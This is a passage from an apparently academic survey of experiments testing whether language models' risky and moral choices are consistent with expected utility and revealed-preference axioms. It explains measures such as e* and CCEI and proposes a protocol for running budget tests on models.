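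- Own decisions: the model acted as a human decision maker and answered one round at a time, with its earlier answers in view.
- Recommendations: the model advised a customer it knew nothing about, and gave all 25 answers in one response.
- Personalised recommendations: the model did the same after seeing 25 choices by one participant in the Dutch survey.

Kim and colleagues report a "deviation from EUT" (expected utility theory) index, which is the perturbation distance e*. They computed it with code published by Echenique and colleagues. Their mean for the Dutch survey was 3.006, almost the same as the 3.03 that Echenique and colleagues found with known probabilities, which confirms that Kim and colleagues ran the version for known probabilities.

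| Who chose | Mean CCEI | Mean e* | Median e* |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, own decisions | 0.998 | 0.106 | 0.087 |
| GPT-4, recommendations | 1.000 | 0.144 | 0.134 |
| GPT-4, personalised recommendations | 0.970 | 0.849 | 0.488 |
| GPT-3.5, own decisions | 1.000 | 0.185 | 0.109 |
| GPT-3.5, recommendations | 0.989 | 0.506 | 0.393 |
| GPT-3.5, personalised recommendations | 0.902 | 1.998 | 1.298 |
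| Dutch adults | 0.881 | 3.006 | 2.711 |

By this measure, GPT-4's choices were far closer to expected-utility maximisation than people's were. Its median e* of 0.087 for its own decisions would fit an agent whose belief about a 50 per cent chance always stays between 48 and 52 per cent, compared with 21 to 79 per cent for the median person. GPT-4 also avoided the dominance violations that give most people a high e*. A run with an e* of 0.087 can contain such a violation only where the two assets' returns differed by less than 9 per cent.

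Kim and colleagues slightly overstate the fit when they conclude that GPT-4's behaviour without customer data is "essentially indistinguishable" from expected-utility maximisation. At least nine in ten of the own-decision runs had a positive e* and so did not fit exactly. The departure may also be systematic. Using a model that can weight the better and worse payoffs differently, Kim and colleagues estimated GPT-4's weight on the better payoff at about 0.53, where expected utility requires 0.5. An agent that followed such a rule without error could have an e* of up to 0.12, so the rule alone could account for GPT-4's typical score. The Dutch participants tended to give extra weight to the worse payoff instead.

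The 300 own-decision runs are not comparable to 300 people, because they all used one model and one set of budgets, and nearly half had the same e* to three decimal places. The comparison with people therefore depends heavily on a single random draw of 25 budgets, whereas each person in the Dutch survey faced a separate draw. The gap between 0.1 and 3 is too large for this to explain, but small differences between the rows for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 mean little.

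### Imitating a customer's mistakes

GPT-4's e* rose sharply when it gave personalised recommendations, apparently because it copied its customers' errors. One person in the Dutch survey had bought more of the expensive claim than the cheaper one on 8 of 25 budgets. After seeing these choices, GPT-4 made the same kind of mistake in its recommendations for four budgets. For one, it advised putting 78 points into an asset that returned $0.42 per point and 22 into one that was equally likely to pay out and returned $0.70. That recommendation alone makes e* at least 0.65.

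Kim and colleagues also gave GPT-4 choices by simulated customers who maximised a utility function without error. The mean e* of its recommendations was between 0.15 and 0.21, whether it was given one choice or 175. This supports the view that the errors came from the human data. For GPT-3.5 the means were between 0.71 and 1.07, so the weaker model made many errors of its own.

An e* for a language model can therefore reflect the model's instructions as much as the model itself. Advice that reproduces a customer's inconsistent choices will score badly, and whether that is a fault depends on what the customer wanted. Kim and colleagues told the model to find the solutions "that the customer likes most", which doesn't make clear whether the model should repeat a choice that costs the customer money for no benefit.

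As in the human surveys, a near-perfect CCEI did not guarantee a low e*. At least three quarters of GPT-4's personalised datasets had a CCEI that rounds to 1.000, and half had an e* of 0.488 or more, so at least a quarter had both. Classifying by CCEI alone would group these datasets with the model's own decisions, although their e* was more than five times the median e* for those decisions.

### What no one has yet measured

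In August 2026, Andrews wrote that revealed-preference tests of subjective expected utility on data from language models "appear not to exist". This is correct, but Andrews does not discuss the experiment by Kim and colleagues, which tested expected utility with known probabilities. So e* values are available for two language models, but only for expected utility with known probabilities.

The results for known probabilities set an upper limit on the subjective distance. For a run with an e* of 0.087, the distance is at most 1.087² − 1, or 0.18, and could be 0. If GPT-4 always slightly favoured asset A, for example, one steady belief that A was more likely to pay out might explain every choice. If it favoured whichever asset gave the better payoff, as the fitted weights suggest, no single belief could explain them all. The subjective distance could be calculated from Kim and colleagues' data,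 because it uses the same prices and bundles as Andrews's payoff-ratio index.

A larger gap is that the two assets were always equally likely to pay. Equal probabilities cancel out of the condition for a best choice, so a model that ignored the stated probabilities and treated the two assets alike would get the same e* as one that used them correctly. The risk tasks of Chen and colleagues and Wang and colleagues also used equal probabilities, so none of these experiments required a model to weight payoffs by unequal ones. Testing that ability would require odds such as 70 to 30, preferably changing between datasets.

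Chen and colleagues say that GPT-3.5 is closer to an expected-utility maximiser than people are, because it put a weight of 0.508 on the better of two equally likely payoffs and people put 0.618 on it. But they obtained these weights by assuming a particular formula for utility and leaving out datasets with a CCEI below 0.95. The comparison therefore covers only fairly consistent agents, and it does not test whether any expected-utility function fits their choices.

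Nobody appears to have published an e* for a model newer than GPT-4, for a task with three or more states, or for prices stated in the reversed form. The reversed form would be especially informative, because GPT-3.5's score of 0.185 might be much worse if the same budgets were worded that way. Kim and colleagues told the models what each point would return, the wording under which GPT-3.5 had done best. With prices reversed, GPT-3.5's purchases barely responded to prices, and in the human surveys people who ignored prices tended to have a high e*.

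*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), the closest later work, presents a model with a list of assets, each with a stated expected return and standard deviation. It estimates utilities from the model's logits, the raw scores from which the model computes the probability of each possible answer. Logits give more information per question than a single choice does. But the model picks from a list and has no budget to divide, so there are no prices or bundles from which to calculate e*.

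## Language models asked to choose between options repeatedly

Most experiments on the consistency of language models involve no budget. The researcher describes two or three options, asks the model to pick one, and repeats the question many times, often with the options in a different order. The options don't have to be sums of money, so the method can cover almost any subject. But a single choice reveals little, because a model that picks a kayak over a national carbon tax may be indifferent between them, and indifference is consistent with any series of choices, including cycles.

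A model that picks the same option 19 times out of 20 presumably prefers it, so researchers judge consistency from how often the model makes each choice. They report either the share of answers that pass some test or how well a curve fits the data. No formula converts these scores into the perturbation distance e*, because a choice between two fixed options involves no prices and does not reveal the rate at which the model would swap one claim for another.

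### What a choice frequency measures

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, by Joy Buchanan and Joshua Foster, gives frequencies an exact interpretation when a model answers with a single token, the unit of text that language models produce. For each possible token i, the model computes a logit uᵢ. At temperature τ it then produces token i with probability

P(i) = exp(uᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ/τ).

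Economists know this formula from random utility models, in which the chooser adds a random shock to the utility of every option and takes the option with the highest total, uᵢ + τεᵢ. The two are identical if the shocks εᵢ are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, where the chance of a shock below z is exp(−exp(−z)). The proof is short:

1. Suppose option i draws the shock ε, and let t = exp(−ε). Option j loses to i if j's own shock is below ε + (uᵢ − uⱼ)/τ, which has probability exp(−t · exp((uⱼ − uᵢ)/τ)).
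2. Because the shocks are independent, multiplying these probabilities gives the chance that i beats every other option.
3. Averaging over all possible values of ε gives the integral of exp(−Kt) from zero to infinity, which is 1/K. K is the sum of exp((uⱼ − uᵢ)/τ) over all options, including i itself.
4. Written out, 1/K is the formula for P(i).

This result holds for any logits, including those of a model that always favours the first option on the list, so it does not show that language models are rational. How often a model chooses an option depends on the temperature τ as well as the gap in utility. The log of the odds between two options is the difference between their logits, divided by τ, so doubling the temperature turns odds of 9 to 1 into odds of 3 to 1 without changing the logits.

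Experiments are therefore needed to tell whether logits behave like utilities. Buchanan and Foster tested twelve models, none of which reasoned before answering, on menus of assets with stated returns and risks. All twelve preferred assets with higher returns and lower risk. To test transitivity, the researchers took triples in which a model preferred a to b and b to c, and checked whether it also preferred a to c. Random answers would pass half the time. Eleven models passed at least 95.7 per cent of the time, and Claude 4.5 Haiku passed 85.7 per cent.

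Features of the menu that should not matter had large effects. When options A and B were the same asset, nine of the twelve models gave one label more than 95 per cent of the probability on average. Adding a third asset worse than the other two also changed the odds between them. GPT-4o's average score on this test was 0.301, corresponding to a 5.6-fold change in the odds. The other models' scores corresponded to changes between 1.2-fold and 15-fold.

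Economists call this second property independence of irrelevant alternatives. Despite the name, it is different from the independence axiom of expected utility, and a model can violate it without departing from expected-utility theory. If the odds of choosing a over b fall from 50:1 to 9:1, the model still prefers a. The order of the two assets could reverse only when they are almost equally good.

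Buchanan and Foster also estimated a utility function for each model. They assumed that the utility of a return of x per cent is x − βx², where a positive β means risk aversion. Every model had a positive β, between 0.003 and 0.011. For the seven models whose logits they could read, the function explained between 89 and 98 per cent of the variation in the logits. The function cannot hold for all returns, because utility eventually falls as returns rise. With a β of 0.011, it peaks at a return of about 45 per cent, and some of the assets could return more than that. The calculation of e* allows only utility functions that always rise with money, so e* cannot be derived even from these fitted utilities.

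In a further experiment, they trained Llama 3.1 8B to choose as if it had a particular β, which is similar to the training that Andrews proposes. With a target of 0.0045, the trained model's β was 0.00456 on new menus. The model also came closer to treating identical assets equally, with its score rising from 0.836 to 0.987. However, training towards one exact utility function made the model less consistent in two other respects. It became more sensitive to irrelevant options, and its transitivity fell from 0.994 to 0.958.

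### Utilities for kayaks and asteroids

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, used a similar random utility model for a much wider range of options. They wrote 500 outcomes, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth, and asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they preferred, allowing only A or B as an answer. They presented the options in both orders, sampled ten answers to each prompt at a temperature of 1, and combined the answers from the two orders.

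In their model, the utility of each outcome varies from one answer to the next, following a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. A computer finds the means and variances that best reproduce the observed frequencies. The 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, so the researchers asked about only some of them, concentrating on outcomes that seemed close in utility or had appeared in few comparisons.

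Mazeika and colleagues conclude that coherence grows with scale. They measured capability by accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and found that the fitted utilities predicted new choices better for more capable models. Cycles among randomly chosen triples of outcomes also became rarer, falling below 1 per cent of triples in the largest models, compared with 25 per cent for an agent that settles each pair by tossing a coin. More capable models also chose more decisively. The researchers treat this as a sign of completeness, but forced choices cannot show whether a model can compare every pair.

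"Utility Engineering" also tested whether models' choices fit expected utility, using lotteries such as a 50 per cent chance of $100 and a 50 per cent chance of nothing. It fitted a utility to each lottery from the model's choices, as for any other outcome, and compared it with the probability-weighted average of the utilities of the lottery's prizes. The average gap was smaller for more capable models. This was also true when the model had to supply the probabilities, as with the outcome that a Democrat wins the 2028 presidential election, which would happen if any one of several candidates won. In those cases the correlation between MMLU accuracy and the gap was −0.68.

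This test bears on continuity and independence, the two of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms that concern lotteries. But the utilities in their theorem come from choices between lotteries, whereas Mazeika and colleagues infer the distances between utilities from how often a model chooses each option, so the two scales need not agree. An agent that always chose the option with the higher expected utility would have choice frequencies of only 0 and 1, which show the order of the outcomes but not the distances between them. Its measured gap would then depend on the fitting procedure. A small gap is evidence for expected-utility maximisation, but its size depends on the pattern of noise in a model's answers as well as on the model's preferences, and it is expressed in units of fitted utility. It therefore does not determine an e*.

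The results also depend on how researchers interpret sensitivity to order. Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o always answered A when choosing between $3,000 and a car, whichever option came first. It reliably chose the money at $10,000 and the car at $1,000. They argue that "always A" is the model's way of expressing indifference, and they record such cases as a 50–50 preference. Combining the two orders made the fitted utilities much better at predicting new choices. However, a fixed bias towards one label would produce the same pattern, because it would also affect only close choices. On either interpretation, the combined answers give some information about how GPT-4o values money and cars, but they overstate how consistent it would seem to a user who asks once.

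### Making an option slightly better

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, doubt that a good fit to a fixed list of outcomes is enough to show that a model has coherent values. They start from the idea that an agent that prefers A to B should also prefer an improved version of A to B. They took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each, giving "ladders" of seven steps. GPT-5.5 then checked whether each step was a real improvement, and 100 of the 146 ladders passed.

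Each model then compared every step with each of 30 fixed statements 20 times, ten in each order. This took about 420,000 questions per model, all at a temperature of 0. Each combination of ladder and statement gives a curve of seven win rates, which should never fall as the outcome improves. Strict monotonicity is the share of a model's 3,000 curves that never fall. The researchers also tested each curve statistically for an upward trend.

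| Model | Never falls, reasoning off | Never falls, reasoning on | Detectable trend, reasoning off | Detectable trend, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 74.3% |
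| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% |

Across 16 model configurations, only 59.5 per cent of curves never fell. But when the models compared two steps of the same ladder directly, they chose the better one 97.3 per cent of the time on average. A falling curve therefore usually points to a violation of transitivity. For example, a model may choose step 5 over step 4, and step 4 over some unrelated statement, but choose that statement over step 5.

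Ajayi and colleagues also found no sign that larger models are more coherent. GPT-5.4 did worse than the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini both with and without reasoning, and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters scored 60.0 per cent, slightly above GPT-5.4 with reasoning. The researchers suggest that distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, may make the small model's values more coherent, but they did not test this.

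The two studies can reach opposite conclusions about similar models because they apply different standards. Three outcomes drawn at random from a varied list are usually far apart in value, so a model can rank them without a cycle even if its judgement is rough. Neighbouring steps on a ladder are close in value, so small fluctuations can reverse their order. Mazeika and colleagues' statistical model also treats an occasional reversal as noise, whereas under strict monotonicity a single fall anywhere in a curve counts as a failure. If each of the six steps independently had a 92 per cent chance of not going down, only 61 per cent of curves would pass, close to the average that Ajayi and colleagues found.

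Mazeika and colleagues studied models ranging from one with half a billion parameters to GPT-4o, and a trend across that range may not continue among stronger models. Their evidence supports the claim that larger models of 2023 and 2024 rank very different outcomes with few cycles, but it does not show that those models, or later ones, can rank similar outcomes reliably.

A weakness of strict monotonicity is that a flat curve passes, so a model that prefers a statement to all seven steps of a ladder passes without showing any sensitivity to the improvements. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score in the study, but its average win rates were flat, and with reasoning only 58 per cent of its curves had a detectable trend. Reasoning reduced the share of curves with a trend in all six models in the table, including the five whose monotonicity it raised. Part of the benefit of reasoning may therefore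 come from firmer choices that leave more curves flat, rather than from better ordering.

At the other extreme, the version of GLM-4.5 that had received only basic training on text scored 10.1 per cent on strict monotonicity. The researchers read its win rates from token probabilities instead of sampled answers, so even a tiny dip could make a curve fail, and its curves came very close to rising steadily. Strict monotonicity counts failures of any size equally, while e* is the size of the largest error, so neither number determines the other.

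Ajayi and colleagues also report large differences between topics. Models did worst on religion and personal freedom and best on life and species. They suggest this is because the training text contains more disagreement about the first two. The evidence for that explanation is weak, because the comparison uses only one ladder about religion, three about personal freedom and four about life and species.

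### Testing transitivity without averaging

Transitivity is harder to define for an agent whose answers vary when the same question is repeated. *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2025) uses two definitions. Under the first, there must be one ranking such that the model picks the higher-ranked option at least half the time in every pair. Under the second, the model may switch between several rankings, but its choice frequencies must equal a weighted average of the choices those rankings imply.

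Researchers tested ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 on sets of five gambles that psychologists had used to look for cycles in human choices. In the first set, the gambles ranged from a 7/24 chance of $5.00 to an 11/24 chance of $4.00. Only 11 of 600 statistical tests gave substantial evidence against transitivity, all for versions that Meta had trained to chat or follow instructions. The lack of such evidence for the other versions is only weak evidence that they had consistent preferences, because an agent that chose by tossing a coin would also satisfy both definitions of transitivity.

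A cycle among these options would not produce an e* either, even though they are money gambles with stated probabilities. An expected-utility maximiser would be indifferent among all five gambles in the first set if its utility for $5.00 were 11/7 times its utility for $4.00 and its utilities for the prizes in between were spaced accordingly. Such an agent is risk-seeking over this range, but it could choose in a cycle without making any error.

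*Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) later applied the same definitions to moral judgements. Five models chose the worse of two wrongs, each described in one sentence and violating one of seven principles, such as loyalty, fairness or physical care. The researchers read the probability of each answer from the model's first token. They tested each model on six groups of descriptions, in two orders, which makes 60 sets of 21 comparisons.

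In 36 of the 60 sets, the choices fitted a single ranking of the seven principles. In 8 sets, they fitted a ranking that the model followed with at least 90 per cent probability in every pair, and 6 of those 8 came from GPT-5.2. In 13 sets, they fitted a mixture of rankings. Choices can fit a single ranking under the first definition without fitting a mixture. For example, a model that always picks x over y and y over z, but picks x over z only half the time, fits a single ranking. It fits no mixture, because every ranking in the mixture would have to place x above y and y above z, and therefore x above z.

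The 36 sets that fit a single ranking are far more than chance would produce, though Wasson and colleagues stress how often the models failed. If a coin toss decided which option a model favoured in each pair, only about one set in 416 would fit. A more serious problem is that reversing the order of the options changed the model's ranking, or the way it failed to have one, in 26 of 30 cases. For one group of descriptions, Grok's ranking was almost completely reversed.

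Sensitivity to order can create an apparent ranking as well as destroy one. If the descriptions in each pair follow a fixed order of principles, a model that always picks the first description will rank the principles perfectly in that order, and reversing the pairs will reverse the ranking. Position may therefore partly explain some of the 36 successes.

Wasson and colleagues then averaged each model's probabilities across all twelve sets. Four of the five models now fitted both a single ranking and a mixture, and their rankings were almost the same, with physical harm as the worst violation and disloyalty as the least bad. For three of the four, no individual set had produced the average ranking. Studies that combine answers before testing for consistency, as Mazeika and colleagues did with the two orders, may therefore find a consistent ranking that is absent from the separate answers.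 But Wasson and colleagues also averaged over different descriptions, which can hide differences that matter, since a model may reasonably judge a mild act of disloyalty differently from a severe one. Averaging over two orders of the same question removes the effect of order, which should not matter.

The experiment tests only whether a ranking exists. It includes no uncertain outcomes, so a model could pass every test and still violate the independence axiom. The model's answers would also provide no evidence about errors in beliefs or prices.

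### Reasoning and the four axioms

The models in the moral experiment answered without reasoning first. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested how reasoning affects models' choices, using questions on completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. They scored each model by the share of its decisions that satisfied these axioms. Models that reasoned before answering scored higher, across model families and sizes.

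The researchers then offered Qwen3-4B, a small model, choices between a sure sum and a gamble. With reasoning switched on, it almost always chose the option with the higher average payoff. Its implied utility rose nearly in proportion to money, it used the stated probabilities with little distortion, and it did not give losses extra weight. Maximising the average payoff is the simplest form of expected-utility maximisation, so a model that calculates each option's average payoff and picks the largest will satisfy every axiom when the outcomes are sums of money. Reasoning could raise axiom scores by leading a model to do this calculation. The scores would then reflect arithmetic, and might not carry over to choices between outcomes without an obvious numerical value.

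Qwen3-4B also strongly preferred a gamble with a known 50 per cent chance of winning to one with unknown odds. That preference alone is consistent with expected utility, because the model may assign the unknown gamble a chance of winning below 50 per cent. The model would violate expected utility only if it also preferred the known gamble when the winning and losing outcomes were swapped, as in Ellsberg's example.

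Emotional prompts could outweigh payoffs in the model's choices. When Tak and colleagues told Qwen3-4B to act as if it were afraid, it refused nearly every gamble, however favourable. When told to feel angry, it accepted gambles with a lower average payoff than the sure sum. Its scores on the axioms fell only modestly under these instructions. A model's choices can thus be fairly consistent within one prompt while its attitude to risk changes greatly between prompts, and a test that uses a single prompt will not detect this.

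An axiom score depends on which questions the researchers include. Doubling the number of easy questions would raise the score without any change in the model. The score also counts a small failure as much as a large one. It therefore cannot substitute for e*, although a model that fails many questions about independence would probably have a positive e* on suitable budgets.

### Probabilities and decisions in medical diagnosis

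The experiments so far either give the model the probabilities or leave them out. In medicine, a model has to estimate them itself. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, asked four models for the probability that a patient had a certain condition. In a separate conversation, they asked the same model to diagnose the condition, rule it out or decline to decide. They did this for 200 patients in each of four medical settings, with five repetitions.

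Yamin and colleagues asked whether the probability a model states could be the belief behind its decision. They assumed nothing about the model's utilities except that these depend only on the action and on whether the patient is ill, and they allowed for random variation in its choices. If the stated probability is the model's real belief, then once we know it, the model's decision should carry no further information about whether the patient is ill. The model should also move towards actions that are more valuable when the patient is ill as the stated probability rises. Yamin and colleagues prove that data with both properties always fit some agent of this type who holds the stated belief, so no further test is possible without stronger assumptions.

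The first property failed in all 16 combinations of model and medical setting, because the models' decisions contained information about the patient that their stated probabilities did not. Taking the decision into account reduced the error in predicting the true diagnosis by about 15 per cent on average for Llama 4 Scout, and by 5 to 6 per cent for DeepSeek R1 and two versions of GPT-5. On the second property, the choices clearly moved in the right direction in nine combinations and moved in the wrong direction in one. In the other six, the evidence was consistent with movement in the right direction but not decisive.

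These results concern the assumption in Savage's theory that a single set of probabilities lies behind an agent's choices. A model can fail even if such probabilities exist. For example, a model that maximised expected utility perfectly but rounded its stated probabilities to the nearest 10 per cent would fail, because its decisions would depend on the unrounded numbers. Yamin and colleagues therefore treat the failures as a fault in the stated probabilities.

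They also checked whether the probabilities were consistent with each other. The probability of illness should equal a weighted average of its probabilities given each possible value of another fact about the patient, such as a symptom. The models usually violated this rule by much more than a simple statistical program did. Models that did well on the decision tests did not necessarily do well on this one.

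In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026), four of the same researchers tried to recover the preferences behind such decisions. Yamin, Tang and colleagues collected stated probabilities and choices in four areas of diagnosis, and looked for the losses from different mistakes that best explained the choices. Suppose there are only two actions, a missed illness carries a loss of m, and a false alarm carries a loss of f. If p is the probability of illness, diagnosing illness is the better choice when p · m is greater than (1 − p) · f. A model that switches to diagnosing illness at a probability of 20 per cent therefore acts as if a missed illness were four times as bad as a false alarm.

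Many of the models tested were fairly coherent internally. They described their own priorities much less reliably, and when a user told them which costs to apply, they often failed to adopt them. A model's choices can therefore be fairly consistent and still reflect priorities other than those it reports or those its user asked for.

The estimates of how bad the model considers each mistake are reliable only if it acts on the probabilities it states. If it switches options at a stated probability of 20 per cent but is acting on a belief of 50 per cent, the switch means that it treats the two mistakes as equally bad. The same ambiguity between beliefs and utilities affects e*. Asking for probabilities separately could help to distinguish them, but only if the model acts on the probabilities it gives. The estimates also don't yield an e*, because they describe the model's apparent preferences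 rather than how consistently it acts on them.

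## How to run the test on a language model

Published budget experiments on language models have used even odds, and most report no score that tests expected utility. A fuller test is quick to run, because a model can answer thousands of budget choices in a few hours. It is harder to decide what counts as one agent and one choice. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that revealed preference theory presumes a single agent choosing from explicit budgets. With a language model, the researcher has only a prompt instead of a budget and a string of text instead of a bundle.

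### Asking the questions

A suitable question might read:

> You are investing 100 tokens for yourself. Exactly one of two events will happen: Red, with probability 70 per cent, or Blue, with probability 30 per cent. A Red claim costs 0.70 tokens and pays $1 if Red happens. A Blue claim costs 0.60 tokens and pays $1 if Blue happens. How many tokens do you spend on Red claims? The rest will go on Blue claims. Answer with one number from 0 to 100. Decimals are allowed.

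The first sentence assigns the model a role, as Andrews suggests, because it is not clear that a model should make the same choices in different roles. A private investor and a charity's treasurer can reasonably take different risks, and a dataset that mixed their choices would make two sensible policies look like a single inconsistent one. The role should not mention caution or boldness, because the test would then partly measure how well the model follows that instruction.

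Stating the probabilities lets the researcher use the version of e* for known odds, and setting them unequal tests whether the model takes them into account. A model that ignores the odds and always spends half its tokens on each claim has an e* of 0 at even odds. At 70 to 30, it acts as if the odds were 1 to 1 instead of 7 to 3, so its e* can come close to 7/3 − 1, or 1.33.

Random prices stop the model from recalling a published experiment and prevent the ties that can hide a GARP violation from the CCEI. The best way to set the prices in the prompt is to draw risk-neutral prices (price divided by probability) and multiply them by the probabilities. In the question above, the risk-neutral prices are 1 and 2. If the ratio of the risk-neutral prices always lies between 1/4 and 4, e* has the same upper limit, 3, whatever the odds. Multiplying both prices by another random number has the same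 effect as changing the income.

In the three human surveys that Echenique and colleagues analysed, about 13 per cent of people reached the ceiling, the highest e* that their budgets allowed, so the score could not rank them against each other. Steeper budgets would raise the ceiling but would also make small mistakes look worse. Because the score depends heavily on which budgets are drawn, the researcher should prepare perhaps ten sets of 25 budgets and give the same ten sets to every model.

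The question asks for one number so that the model always spends its whole budget. The formulas take the cost of the chosen bundle as the income, so they do not account for unspent money. A model that left 20 of its 100 tokens unused would get the same score as one that had only 80. If the prompt asks for two amounts instead, the researcher must check that they add up. Seror listed 100 ready-made answers because models often make arithmetic mistakes when they have to satisfy a constraint. Asking for one number leaves the arithmetic to the researcher's code and, unlike a list, lets the model choose any point on the budget line.

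Each question should go into a new conversation, as in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*. In a shared conversation, the model can copy the pattern of its earlier answers, and the score then partly measures how closely it does so. Andrews's proof about ties also relies on asking each question in a separate conversation.

### Computing the scores

The researcher converts each answer into quantities and solves the linear program for e*. It is worth running the code first on the three small datasets worked by hand earlier, whose values of e* are 1, 0.414 and 1. The same quantities and prices give the CCEI and EU efficiency, and the three scores together are more informative than any of them alone:

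- A low CCEI means that the choices contradict each other under any increasing utility function.
- A CCEI near 1 with poor scores on the other two suggests a steady policy that is not expected utility, such as ignoring the odds.
- A high e* with an EU efficiency near 1 usually means a cheap mistake on a steep budget.

Since e* assumes risk aversion, the researcher should also count the answers that put every token on one claim. If many of them put the tokens on the claim with the higher risk-neutral price, the model may be risk-seeking, and EU efficiency without the assumption of risk aversion is the fairer measure.

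Adding states makes EU efficiency much harder to compute. With 25 choices and two states, there are at most 51 payoffs, including zero, and so up to 51² = 2,601 grid bundles. With three states, there are up to 76 payoffs and 76³ = 438,976 bundles. The linear program for e* grows far more slowly.

### Different answers to the same question

Language models usually sample their answers, so the same question can produce different allocations. This variation alone does not violate the theory. Suppose heads and tails are equally likely, the prices are (1, 2) and the income is 10. A model buys (6, 2) the first time and (4, 3) the second. Both bundles cost 10, so neither choice reveals a strict preference, and GARP holds.

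The two answers also fit expected utility. Within the budget, both maximise expected utility for an agent whose utility rises by 2 for each unit of payoff up to 10/3, the payoff guaranteed by buying equal numbers of the two claims, and by 1 for each unit after that. So e* is 0. The same utility function fits every bundle on this budget line with at least as many heads claims as tails claims. Asking the question a thousand times would therefore leave e* at 0 unless the model at some point bought more of the expensive claim than of the cheap one.

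Noise starts to affect the score when the researcher adds another budget. Suppose the model also buys (5, 1) at prices (2, 3). The two choices fit expected utility exactly if the first was (6, 2), but not if it was (4, 3). In the second case, the pairs (5, 4) and (3, 1) form a test sequence whose price ratios multiply to 2/1 × 2/3 = 4/3, and since no payoff cancels, e* is √(4/3) − 1 = 0.155. The score therefore depends on which of two equally acceptable answers the model happened to give to the first question.

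Averaging the answers to each question can remove a real inconsistency or create one that was not there. For example, the average of (6, 2) and (4, 3) is (5, 2.5), which fits expected utility together with (5, 1). To see how averaging can create an inconsistency, suppose a model follows each of two policies half the time, with heads and tails still equally likely. Under the first policy, it buys the cheaper claim until it has 28 and then buys the other claim. Under the second, it secures 7 in both states and spends the rest on the cheaper claim.

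| | Prices (1, 2), 28 tokens | Prices (1, 4), 36 tokens | e* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim for 28 | (28, 0) | (28, 2) | 0 |
| Secure 7 first | (14, 7) | (8, 7) | 0 |
| Average of the two | (21, 3.5) | (18, 4.5) | 0.414 |

Each policy maximises expected utility for some risk-averse agent. The first agent gains almost nothing from payoffs above 28, and the second values the first 7 units far more than the rest. The averages violate even GARP, because the first average bundle would have cost 35 of the 36 tokens available in the second choice, and the second would have cost 27 of the 28 available in the first. Consistency depends on the relation between an agent's choices across budgets, and averaging each budget separately combines choices that maximise different utility functions.

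A better approach is to keep the individual answers and score many possible datasets:

1. Ask each question about 20 times, in separate conversations.
2. Pick one of the 20 answers at random for each budget, which gives one dataset.
3. Compute e*, the CCEI and EU efficiency for that dataset.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a thousand times and report the median and the spread.

For the two policies, this gives an e* of 0 in three quarters of the datasets and 0.414 in the remaining quarter, where (28, 0) is paired with (8, 7). The distribution shows what a user would get by asking each question once, but the average and a single run do not.

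Resampling adds no new information, however. If a model makes a serious slip in 2 per cent of its answers to a question, there is only a 33 per cent chance that 20 answers will include at least one. The researcher also cannot use a thousand resampled datasets from one set of budgets to tell how the model would have done on another set, so the results for each set should be shown separately.

Setting the temperature to 0 reduces the randomness, but the test then covers only the answers the model gives when it always picks the most probable next token. These can be more or less consistent than the answers users see at an ordinary temperature.

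### Tests built for random choice

Economists face a similar problem when they observe a population's purchases without knowing who bought what. They ask whether the purchase frequencies could come from a mixture of agents, each with a stable utility function. For a language model, the population is the set of policies it might follow on a given occasion.

The economists Daniel McFadden and Marcel Richter found the exact condition. It applies to any list of questions, with repeats allowed, and any way of marking some of the possible answers to each. The agent has some probability of giving a marked answer to each question, and the sum of these probabilities must not exceed the largest number of marked answers that any single consistent agent could give.

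In the example of the two policies, we mark any answer to one question that would have cost less than the full budget in the other. The bundles (28, 0) and (8, 7) are both marked. Giving marked answers to both questions would violate GARP, so a consistent agent gives at most one. For a mixture of consistent agents, the probabilities of a marked answer to each question can therefore add up to at most 1. The model gives each marked answer half the time, so its probabilities add up to exactly 1. Its choices pass as a mixture of consistent agents, although its average choices violate GARP.

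Yuichi Kitamura and Jörg Stoye developed a statistical test of this condition for budget data. It cuts each budget line into pieces where other budget lines cross it, and lists every combination of pieces that a single consistent agent could choose. It then finds the mixture of these combinations that comes closest to the observed frequencies. Simulation shows whether the remaining gap is larger than sampling error would explain.

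The test must allow for sampling error. In a mixture of consistent agents, adding an option to a menu cannot make an existing option more popular. But suppose a model has a 50 per cent chance of choosing some option from both a small menu and a larger one. With 20 answers to each, the option will appear more popular in the larger menu 44 per cent of the time by chance.

*Detecting Inconsistency in AI Agents*, the documentation of the PrefGraph software package for such tests, describes a test of GPT-4o-mini. The model chose from menus of two or three actions in office tasks such as routing a customer's complaint, and answered each menu 20 times at a temperature of 0.7. It gave mixed answers on only 8 to 12 per cent of the menus, so most of its contradictions were repeatable and more samples would not have removed them. In one such contradiction, it chose a phone interview over putting a job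 applicant on hold, but switched to holding when the menu also included rejection.

A test of this type for expected utility would allow only combinations of answers with an e* of 0. The number of combinations is the main obstacle. With 11 possible answers per question, 25 questions give more than 10²⁶ combinations, but five questions give only 161,051, which a computer can check one by one. The test would complement e* but could not replace it, because a model that was extremely cautious half the time and reckless the other half could pass.

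### Benchmarks and the power of the test

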